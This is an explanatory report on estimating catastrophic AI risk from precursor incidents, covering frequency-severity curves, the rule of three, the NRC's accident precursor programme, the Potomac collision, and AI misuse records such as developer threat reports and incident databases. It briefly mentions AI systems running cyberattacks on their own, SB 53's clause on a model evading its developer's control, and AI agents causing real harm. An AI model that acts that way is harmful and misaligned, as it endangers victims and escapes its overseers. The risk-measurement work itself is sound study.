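# Estimating catastrophic AI risk from precursor incidents and lower-severity misuse data

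## Frequency-severity curves and the problem of estimating events that have not happened

Catastrophic AI risk estimation tries to quantify how often AI systems will contribute to disasters such as mass-casualty attacks or billion-dollar cyberattacks. Records of small harms and thwarted attempts are plentiful, because criminals use AI models for fraud and network intrusions, and AI companies block requests that touch on weapons. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-enabled catastrophes, so analysts have to estimate their frequency from the lesser events that do happen. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they study precursors, which are observed events that would have become catastrophes if specified further failures had also occurred.

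The frequency-severity curve is a standard way for insurers and safety engineers to compare small and large events. For each level of harm, it shows how many events per year analysts expect to reach or exceed that level.

### How the curve works

The curve multiplies two quantities:

F(x) = λ × P(X ≥ x)

Here λ is the total number of events per year, X is the severity of a single event, and P(X ≥ x) is the chance that an event is at least as severe as x. The formula is based on a model that insurers call the compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each event's loss comes from the same distribution, regardless of how many events came before. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this model as its starting point for AI risk.

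Suppose that 200 AI-assisted frauds and intrusions a year each cost their victims at least $10,000. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Loss of at least | Share of events | Events per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100% | 200 | 2 days |
| $100,000 | 20% | 40 | 9 days |
| $1 million | 4% | 8 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| $10 million | 0.8% | 1.6 | 7 to 8 months |
| $100 million | 0.16% | 0.32 | 3 years |
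| $1 billion | 0.032% | 0.064 | 16 years |

The rows are cumulative, so the 8 events a year in the third row include the 1.6 in the fourth. The frequency F(x) also gives the chance of at least one event of size x or larger within t years, which is 1 − e^(−F(x)t). For the billion-dollar row, that chance is 6% in one year and 47% in ten. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, want risk models to report the chance of passing a given level of harm within a given time, because regulators can compare it with a limit.

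Civil engineers draw the same curve for deaths, usually with probabilities in place of frequencies, and call it an F-N curve. They use logarithmic scales on both axes so that minor accidents and disasters fit on one page. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* gives an example with two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people with a probability of 1 in 100 per year and one that kills 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths, 0.2 a year. Each accident accounts for half of that, although the deadlier one is a tenth as likely.

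### The tail and the line drawn by SB 53

The rare, high-severity end of the curve is its tail. In the invented table, each tenfold rise in loss cuts the frequency only fivefold, so the tail accounts for most of the cost. If every event is valued at the bottom of its band, all the events below $1 billion together cost about $50 million a year, while events of $1 billion or more, which happen once every sixteen years on average, cost $64 million a year. Distributions like this are heavy-tailed, and Perrier (2025) writes in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* that rare extreme events dominate aggregate risk in them. A typical year has no event of $1 billion or more, so an analyst who added up only that year's losses would miss more than half the cost.

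Whether AI misuse has such a tail is an open question. A large annual total does not settle it, because the total can reach many billions of dollars without any single incident coming near $1 billion. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause an extra $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm, using inputs they describe as illustrative. About 73% of that sum comes from phishing, business email fraud and commodity malware.

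The distinction has legal weight in California, where SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses, from a single incident. An attack that killed three people and seriously injured sixty would therefore meet the threshold. Legislators chose these figures, and an analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths. Moving the threshold changes the point at which an analyst reads the frequency-severity curve but doesn't change the curve itself.

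SB 53 also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of cyberattacks, from January 2023 to mid-November 2026, in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them and ran the attack on its own in only 25. Most of the 197 would probably fall outside the cyberattack clause even if they had each cost $5 billion. The harm thresholds are the useful part of the statute for estimating frequencies, so "catastrophe" from here on means a single incident that crosses either threshold with a material contribution from AI, whether a human or the AI directed it.

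### What a clean record can show

Public records contain no confirmed catastrophe in this sense. Doctors often face similar zero counts, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

The first check is already a problem for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. If a ransomware gang secretly used a model in a billion-dollar attack, the records could list it as ordinary crime.

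The second check has a precise answer, the rule of three. Take n independent trials, each with the same probability p of disaster. The chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − p)^n. Now raise p until a clean record would be a surprise, by convention something with a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting zero deaths from the then new keyhole operations to use this rule. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

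The bound from the rule of three can be too loose to be useful. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, which 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule puts the risk at no more than 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent's known risk was 0.15%, a twelfth of that bound. At the old agent's rate, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions about 78% of the time.

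For catastrophes, the natural unit is time. If they occur at a rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T. AI chatbots have been widely used for about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the upper bound is 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next twelve months would be 53%. This bound adds little to what people could conclude without statistics, and lowering it to one catastrophe a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

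A period without events also does little to settle disagreements about the rate. Suppose one analyst believes the invented rate in the table, 0.064 a year, and another believes a rate ten times lower. Four years without an event had a 77% chance under the first view and a 97% chance under the second, so the evidence favours the second view by a factor of only 1.26.

Billions of conversations with AI models have passed without catastrophe, so using conversations as n gives a tiny number, 3 divided by several billion. But that number is a risk per conversation, and multiplying it by the conversations held in a year gives an annual rate of the same order as before. Changing the unit does introduce exposure, the amount of activity in which events could occur, measured in units such as reactor-years, flights, users or queries. Aviation rules set limits per unit of exposure. Murray, Barrett and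 colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

The upper bound on the rate of AI catastrophes is higher if we count user-years instead of calendar years, because use has grown. The early years were quiet partly because few people were using the technology. Suppose the four years saw 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 billion users. The total is 2 billion user-years, so the bound is 1.5 catastrophes per billion user-years. At the latest year's level of use, that is 1.5 catastrophes a year, twice the bound from counting calendar years.

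All of this assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing the events does not change over the period studied or forecast. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 incidents for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The average over the whole period is about 74 a year, but the 2026 rate is about 200 a year. Better reporting may explain some of that growth, but a constant rate is hard to defend. Lengthening T by adding the years before capable AI is a problem for the same reason. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, but years without capable models can only bound the risk without them.

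An estimate of a risk can also be far lower than its upper bound. Winkler and colleagues start by assuming that the new contrast agent is probably about as risky as the old one. After the 167 clean cases, they estimate the risk at 0.022%, about one-eightieth of the rule-of-three ceiling. Nearly all of that difference comes from what doctors knew about the old agent. Outside information matters even more for AI catastrophes, where there are only four years of data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggests that analysts may need expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgments, where historical data are sparse or absent. But experts struggle to give informed judgments without data to calibrate on, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and most of the available data concern smaller events.

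### Two routes from small events to large ones

One method is to extrapolate the slope of the severity distribution. An analyst whose records stop at $10 million would have only the first four rows of the invented table. In those rows, the frequency falls fivefold with each tenfold increase in loss. Extending that pattern two more steps, to $1 billion, gives an estimate of 1.6 ÷ 5 ÷ 5 = 0.064 events a year.

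The estimate depends heavily on how fast frequency is assumed to fall beyond $10 million. If it fell tenfold per step, the estimate would be 0.016 events a year, or one in about 60 years. If it fell threefold, the estimate would be 0.18, or one in less than six years. The analyst can't tell from the four rows which is right. Statisticians summarise the steepness of the decline in a single number, the tail index, but an index fitted to small losses describes large ones only if the same process produces both. That may not be true here, because a gang that steals card details and a group that wants to release a pathogen may have nothing in common except the software.

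The other method estimates how close each event came to catastrophe, without using the slope. Suppose, again with invented figures, that intruders use an AI model to get into the control network of a water utility, and that staff remove them before they touch the chemical dosing. An analyst lists what else would have had to happen for a catastrophe and estimates the probability of each step. The intruders would have had to stay unnoticed for another day (20%), then defeat the automatic limit on dosing (5%), and the water would have had to reach thousands of people before a warning did (10%). The product, 1 in 1,000, is the conditional catastrophe probability, the chance that this precursor would have ended in catastrophe given what had already happened. Eight such intrusions a year would imply 0.008 catastrophes a year, or one in 125 years.

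Multiplying the percentages is exact as long as each one takes the earlier failures as given. Anterola and colleagues build their attack chains on the same principle, and warn about steps that attackers can pass by more than one method. If the water intruders had a second, independent method of defeating the dosing limit, also with a 5% chance of success, their chance of passing that step would rise to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. This would almost double the final estimate, and an analyst could easily leave the second method out.

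Estimating the slope requires only a list of losses, without any understanding of how they happened. The closeness calculation requires a detailed account of each incident and considerable judgment, but it can use events that caused no losses. Both methods are subject to what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A kind of catastrophe with no smaller versions in the records adds nothing to either estimate.

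### Harm, failed attempts, blocked requests and uplift

Records of AI misuse include both harm that occurred and attempts that failed. Harm that occurred belongs on the frequency-severity curve because it has a severity, in dollars or casualties. Failed attempts mostly do not, since their loss is close to zero, but they can serve as precursors. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), a report in the insurance trade press, describes a campaign in which hackers used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies. A loss database would record the breaches at most, so it would omit the failed attempts, which are evidence of how well the defences held.

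Requests that an AI company blocked are even weaker evidence. They are a subset of flagged queries, which are requests that a classifier or reviewer marks as possibly harmful, whether or not the model refuses them. A thousand blocked questions about nerve agents might come from a thousand chemistry students or from one determined person with forty accounts. To learn anything about catastrophic risk from such a count, an analyst needs to know how many of the people asking meant harm, how many had the means to cause it, and what they did after the refusal.

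For every kind of record, we also need to work out what AI changed. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale due to AI. To calculate the resulting harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. Suppose that without AI, 1,000 attempts a year would succeed 2% of the time, at $1 million per success, for a loss of $20 million. With AI, 1,500 attempts succeed 3% of the time, at the same loss per success, for $45 million. AI has added $25 million, but if every attacker now uses AI, a count of losses "involving AI" would include the full $45 million.

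Choosing a high no-AI baseline out of caution can understate the uplift from AI. If an analyst sets the baseline success rate at 2.9%, the baseline loss is $29 million and the uplift is only $16 million. Winkler and colleagues found the same problem with a screening test for newborns. When they used a rule-of-three upper bound for the false-positive rate, a child who tested positive had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% under their best estimate of the rate.

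That baseline is also getting harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks made without AI to become scarce as attackers use it routinely. The only way left to measure uplift may then be an experiment in which recruited participants attempt the same tasks with and without a model.

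## How nuclear and aviation regulators use accident precursors

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated how close reactor incidents came to severe core damage, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and if every means of cooling it fails, the fuel overheats and can melt.

### WASH-1400 and Three Mile Island

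In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Its analysts had almost no reactor accidents to count, so they listed chains of failures that could damage a core and multiplied the probabilities of the failures in each chain. In 1978 the Lewis committee reviewed the study, criticised it, and told the NRC to make more use of records from working plants. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts that the committee wanted precursors analysed with the WASH-1400 method as they occurred.

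On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve then stuck open, cooling water escaped, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its accident precursor programme that summer.

Relief valves had stuck open before the Three Mile Island accident. *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983), a memo by the NRC's research director, lists one case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 and another at Three Mile Island Unit 2 itself on 29 March 1978, the day after that reactor first started up.

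### From event report to conditional probability

The data come from licensee event reports, which plant operators must by law file with the NRC whenever a safety function fails or degrades, or the plant departs from the terms of its licence. The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at every plant, and Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute.

Minarick and Kukielka, two engineers working for a contractor, wrote the first precursor study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and kept any that described two or more failures, a complete loss of outside power, or a plant behaving differently from its design, among other criteria. That left 529 for detailed review, of which 169 qualified as precursors.

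Analysts scored each precursor with an event tree. The tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of feedwater, and branches at each safety function according to whether it works. Each branch ends in either a safe reactor or a damaged core. The analysts assigned a failure probability of 1 to the functions that had already failed, gave the others their usual failure probabilities, and added up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the nuclear version of the conditional catastrophe probability.

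Many reports describe a fault that staff found before anything else went wrong, such as a backup pump that failed a routine test. The analysts estimate how many initiating events to expect while the pump was out of order. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant loses its feedwater once every two years, the pump is out of order for a tenth of a year, and the remaining defences fail once in 1,000 times. The probability of core damage is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. If nobody knew when the pump had broken, Minarick and Kukielka assumed it had been out of order for half the interval between tests. They also allowed for repairs, assuming a 90% chance of success if staff could fix the fault from the control room, 50% if they had to go to the equipment, and zero if no quick repair was possible.

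The risk estimate for the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama depends heavily on analysts' judgments. The fire started in a room full of control cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling. Minarick and Kukielka treated high-pressure cooling as lost. They assigned a 25% chance to the operators failing to lower the reactor's pressure and, if they succeeded, a 10% chance to the low-pressure pumps failing. Either failure would have damaged the core, so the probability of damage from these two paths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 0.325. The remaining branches, which include long-term cooling, bring the estimated probability of core damage to 0.39.

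The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reanalysed the fire with a similar tree. It put the probabilities of the same three failures at 5%, 6% and 1%, which gives 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035, less than a hundredth of the original score.

Much of the gap comes from one small pump that normally serves the control rods and kept running throughout the fire. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) found that opening one valve would have raised the pump's flow to about 225 gallons a minute. About 218 would have been enough to keep the core covered. The operators never opened the valve, and we cannot tell from the records how likely they were to open it if their other measures had failed.

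The NRC now counts an incident as a precursor if its conditional probability of core damage is at least 10⁻⁶. A precursor is "important" at 10⁻⁴ and "significant" at 10⁻³, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. When the incident is a fault rather than an initiating event, staff apply the same cut-offs to the increase in core damage probability over the time the fault lasted. By the 10⁻³ standard, 52 of the original 169 precursors were significant.

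### The estimator and the 1969–1979 result

To get a frequency, analysts add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the exposure:

frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Here p₁ to pₙ are the conditional probabilities of the n precursors, and T is the number of reactor-years in which they occurred. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning. In theory, the expected number of accidents is found by multiplying the chance that each possible starting condition arises by the chance that it then leads to core damage, and adding up the results. Nobody knows how likely each condition is, but common conditions appear in the records more often than rare ones, so a sum over the observed precursors gives each condition roughly the right weight. Bayesian versions of the formula add prior knowledge. None of these versions needs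 a fixed ratio of minor to major accidents, such as the one the safety writer Herbert Heinrich proposed in the 1930s, because each event has its own probability.

Minarick and Kukielka used records from 1969–1979, covering 432 reactor-years, to estimate between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ cases of severe core damage per reactor-year. Events at Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for most of the upper figure. At Rancho Seco, in California, a dropped light bulb cut the power to instruments in 1978, and the plant's steam generators ran dry. The table's first three rows use the probabilities in Minogue's memo, and the fourth is the remainder.

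| Event | Conditional probability | Contribution per reactor-year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 51% |
| Browns Ferry | 0.39 | 0.9 × 10⁻³ | 20% |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.6 × 10⁻³ | 13% |
| Everything else | 0.30 in total | 0.7 × 10⁻³ | 16% |
| Total | 1.94 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 100% |

The lower figure includes an approximate correction for double counting. It is smaller than 1/432, or 2.3 × 10⁻³, the rate from counting Three Mile Island alone.

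For a fleet of 100 reactors, the range implies a core damage accident every two to six years. Risk studies of individual plants at the time estimated an average of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents per reactor-year, which is one-fifteenth to one-sixth of the precursor estimate.

### The critique and the NRC's answer

Soon afterward, in August 1982, Purple (1982) told the NRC's licensing boards in *Board Notification* that the number was a contractor's assessment of past risk and did not represent an NRC position. Purple added that changes the NRC had since required should remove about 85% of the risk.

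INPO then argued that the estimate was thirty times too high. Minogue replied that INPO had apparently reached that factor by leaving out Three Mile Island, and that like-for-like comparisons gave a factor of four to seven. INPO had also averaged the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide without searching the foreign records for more precursors, which lowers the estimate because it counts the extra operating time but not any precursors that occurred during it.

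Other objections were harder to dismiss. Screening depended on the reader's judgment. When INPO applied its own criteria to the 52 significant events, it rejected 14 of them. Basin and colleagues thought any screening system would have this problem, and pointed out that INPO might have found additional events if it had searched more widely. (They worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, though on a separate team.)

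The reports had gaps. Plants did not have to report a loss of feedwater, one of the main initiating events, so the analysts estimated its frequency from other data. The analysts could also misread a plant they had never visited. The owner of the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin complained that they had misunderstood the reactor's cooling systems, and the correction cut one event's score from 1.8 × 10⁻² to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

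The statistics were based on the assumptions that events occur at random at a constant rate and that all reactors are alike, but the estimated reliability of backup feedwater systems varied by up to a factor of 100 between plants. Ignoring this variation has a limited effect on an estimate of the fleet's total number of accidents, because the worst plants contribute most of them. However, the average is a misleading measure of the risk at a typical plant.

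The precursor estimator itself overstates risk by counting some failures twice. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten losses of feedwater occur, the backup pumps also fail in one of them, and the last defence fails once in 100 times. The expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.01. The precursor method scores the event with the failed pumps at 0.01. It scores the other nine at 0.1 × 0.01 each, because the pumps' record now includes one failure in ten. The total is 0.019, almost twice the right answer, because the method counts the pump failure once as an observed event and again in the failure probability it applies to the other nine. Minarick and Kukielka thought their figure might be up to three times too high for this reason, and some NRC staff suspected a larger overestimate.

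The score of 1 for Three Mile Island raises a similar problem. Wheatley and colleagues point out that although core damage happened, it would not necessarily happen every time in the same circumstances. The relief valve could have closed. An analyst who scored only the early part of the sequence, and treated the valve and the operators' response as chance events, would get a lower number.

In response, the programme's contractors lowered the range to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. They also sent their next draft to the plants concerned, and more than 80% of the utilities sent back useful comments. Minogue ranked identifying the most dangerous events as the programme's most reliable aim and estimating the overall frequency of core damage as its least reliable, because each further step along an event tree replaces observation with extrapolation. The reports for 1984 to 1986 dropped the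 industry average. By 1994 analysts had replaced the generic event trees with 75 plant-specific models.

The estimate for 1980–1981 was far lower, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without severe core damage. Even at a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻³, the bottom of the original range, the chance of such a record is about 1 in 900. The accident record alone can't show whether the plants became much safer or the first estimate was much too high. Wheatley and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their own precursor analysis finds a hundredfold fall, which they credit to the changes made after Three Mile Island.

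### Recent results

US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. NRC staff dismissed 141 of them at the first screening and analysed the other 24, from which they identified nine precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). A tenth precursor, a failed diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, came from an inspection and had no event report.

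For initiating events, the cut-off can rise above 10⁻⁶ to the plant's own conditional probability for an unrecoverable loss of feedwater and of the condenser, its normal route for getting rid of heat. This screens out routine shutdowns. Waterford also had a transformer fire in March 2024, but it did not count as a precursor because its conditional probability was 6 × 10⁻⁶, below the plant's cut-off of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

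Between 2015 and 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the combined risk. This concentration makes the total risk much less precise. If the two contributed equally, its relative standard error is about 46%, compared with 12% if all 74 were equally serious. Hunter finds no significant trend in the total risk and takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that oversight is working. With this much uncertainty, however, the analysis could miss a large change.

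The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. According to a Federal Register notice (2026) from the same day, no event at a commercial reactor in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which the NRC must report to Congress. Those criteria include significant precursors, so there were presumably none that year.

### Aviation and the Washington collision

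Aviation regulators collect precursors through both compulsory and voluntary reports. In the United States, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of accidents and certain serious incidents. Air traffic controllers must report suspected cases of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. NASA has also run a voluntary, confidential system since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their own mistakes, NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. These confidential reports reveal errors that nobody else would have noticed. But because they are voluntary, their number may rise only because people have become more willing to report.

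Airlines score events more roughly than the NRC does. In one widely used method, which an industry working group called ARMS published in 2010, analysts judge what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had turned into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers were. The two answers select a score from a grid that runs from 1 to 2,500. An event tree also combines outcomes and barriers, but the ARMS scores are not probabilities, so adding them up does not give an expected number of accidents.

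On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) cites failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

In March 2025 the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of these precursors, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

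An analyst could have applied the NRC's estimator to those numbers. If each of the 85 closest encounters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, a figure invented for illustration, the expected total would be 0.085 collisions in 39 months, or one every 38 years at a single airport. Even that rate would be alarming for airliners full of passengers. The encounters were already on record, but a real analysis would also need a defensible conditional probability of collision, based on the aircraft's paths and how often pilots see each other in time.

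The final report places much of the blame on how the FAA handled this evidence. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the agency put a helicopter route too close to one runway's approach path without adequate safeguards, then failed to act on data and repeated warnings of a growing collision risk. An organisation can collect precursors for years with no safety benefit if nobody is responsible for using them to estimate the risk and responding to it.

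### What the method depends on

Precursor analysis suits reactors partly because engineers know most of the ways a core can melt. Even so, Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010. New kinds of failure also take a long time to score. In 2002 inspectors found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, and the NRC had to commission laboratory work and new models to estimate the chance of a leak. The analysis was still in peer review more than two years later, according to *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004). When an event fits no known sequence, analysts have no event tree from which to calculate its conditional probability.

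Analysts must also be able to estimate how likely the remaining barriers are to fail. Nuclear plants test their backup pumps and generators on a schedule, and the results build a record of how often this equipment fails. These records can still be thin. The 1982 estimate of the failure rate for backup feedwater relied on eight events, and INPO's estimate was a fifth as large. Analysts have no comparable tests for estimating how often someone planning a poisoning would back out.

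The estimator's numerator comes from compulsory reporting, and its denominator is a count of reactor-years. The NRC knows how many reactors are running on any given day. If exposure is unknown, an analyst who sees incidents double in a year can't tell whether the activity has become more dangerous or more common.

The method also assumes stationarity, meaning that the underlying risk doesn't change over time. The NRC treated 1969–1979 as a period of little regulatory change and warned against projecting its results beyond the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors often run for decades with the same basic design, so ten years of precursors can describe the fleet operating now, but AI developers replace their models far more often.

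Finally, a reactor's hazards do not adapt to its defences. After 1979 the NRC required better backup feedwater systems. In pressurised-water reactors, the most common American type, loss of feedwater had accounted for about 60% of the estimated risk in 1969–1979, excluding the three largest events. In the 1980–1981 data it accounted for almost none, although that comparison includes only eight serious events. Improving the pumps did not make valves or cables fail more often. A criminal group that loses access to one AI model can switch to another, so an analyst cannot assign a fixed failure rate to account blocking as an engineer would to a pump.

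## Which records of AI misuse exist and what they count

No agency collects reports of AI misuse the way the NRC collects event reports from reactors. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies that investigate their own users, researchers who catalogue news stories, and police who take complaints from victims. Depending on the source, an entry may be a banned account, a news event or a complaint, so the totals cannot be added together.

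### Developers' threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, fraud, influence campaigns, surveillance, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The number of cases therefore depends on what investigators found notable, so an analyst can't turn it into a rate. The detail is still valuable for precursor analysis, which requires knowing how each attack unfolded.

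*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the researchers chose those with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found 13,873 actions across these accounts. This selection probably favours busy accounts over ones that Anthropic shut down after a few prompts.

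The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attacks or attackers. Of the 832 accounts, 574 were used to develop tools, mostly malware, with Anthropic's model, Claude, and only 54 were used for help moving through a network the user had already entered. Some of that malware may never have reached a victim. One person can open several accounts, and a team can share one.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers accept that better detection may have contributed. The score can't serve as the severity axis of a frequency-severity curve because only 30 of the points reflect actual or potential impact. Up to 35 reflect the actor's intent and skill, and up to 35 reflect how much the model and its interface could help, so an account could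 score 70 without harming anyone.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains eight case studies, including four on covert influence operations and three on scams. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites three comparable reports by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the latest from May 2026, on how attackers use AI to exploit software flaws and break into networks. The paper also puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. This gives a rough measure of OpenAI's exposure, but dividing the eight cases by it would not give the rate of misuse, because the cases were hand-picked.

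The companies' reports can overlap. Attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so two developers could each describe part of the same campaign.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors review them. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), by the database's director, gives a larger number because it counts news reports, and several can describe one incident. Because 123 named contributors sent 84% of all submissions, a fairly small group largely determines what gets in.

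The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) at the time of the same count. The monitor's software groups news articles into events, and a language model classifies them. Articles that appear more than four days apart can become separate incidents even when they describe the same event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had contributed to self-harm, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

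*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC repository, and found 9,001 distinct incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The companies that provide or deploy the AI reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Researchers would have to sort most of the 9,001 before using them to study misuse, because the databases also include accidents, discrimination and faulty products. McGregor suggests separating misuse from accidents and from attacks in which the AI system is the target.

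The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and score each incident's severity across ten categories of harm. It contains no new incidents, so adding its entries to the database's would count the same incidents twice. An analyst could plot a severity curve from the scores, but the tracker's developers warn of sampling bias and recommend treating trends as indicative only.

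In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) focus on AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. They collected 602 candidate records, merged the duplicates, and kept 487. They also recorded whether each event harmed a real party or only demonstrated that harm was possible. Real harm occurred in 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, and in 179 of the other 202 records, which are attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker.

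The overall share with real harm, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many researchers published demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts estimates incidence (how often new events occur) or prevalence (how common they are). Individual publishers also affect the share with real harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, dropping one prolific research site raises it from 24% to 31%.

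None of these databases includes exposure, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it separately for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. They could not determine a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported.

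### Police complaints and reports required by law

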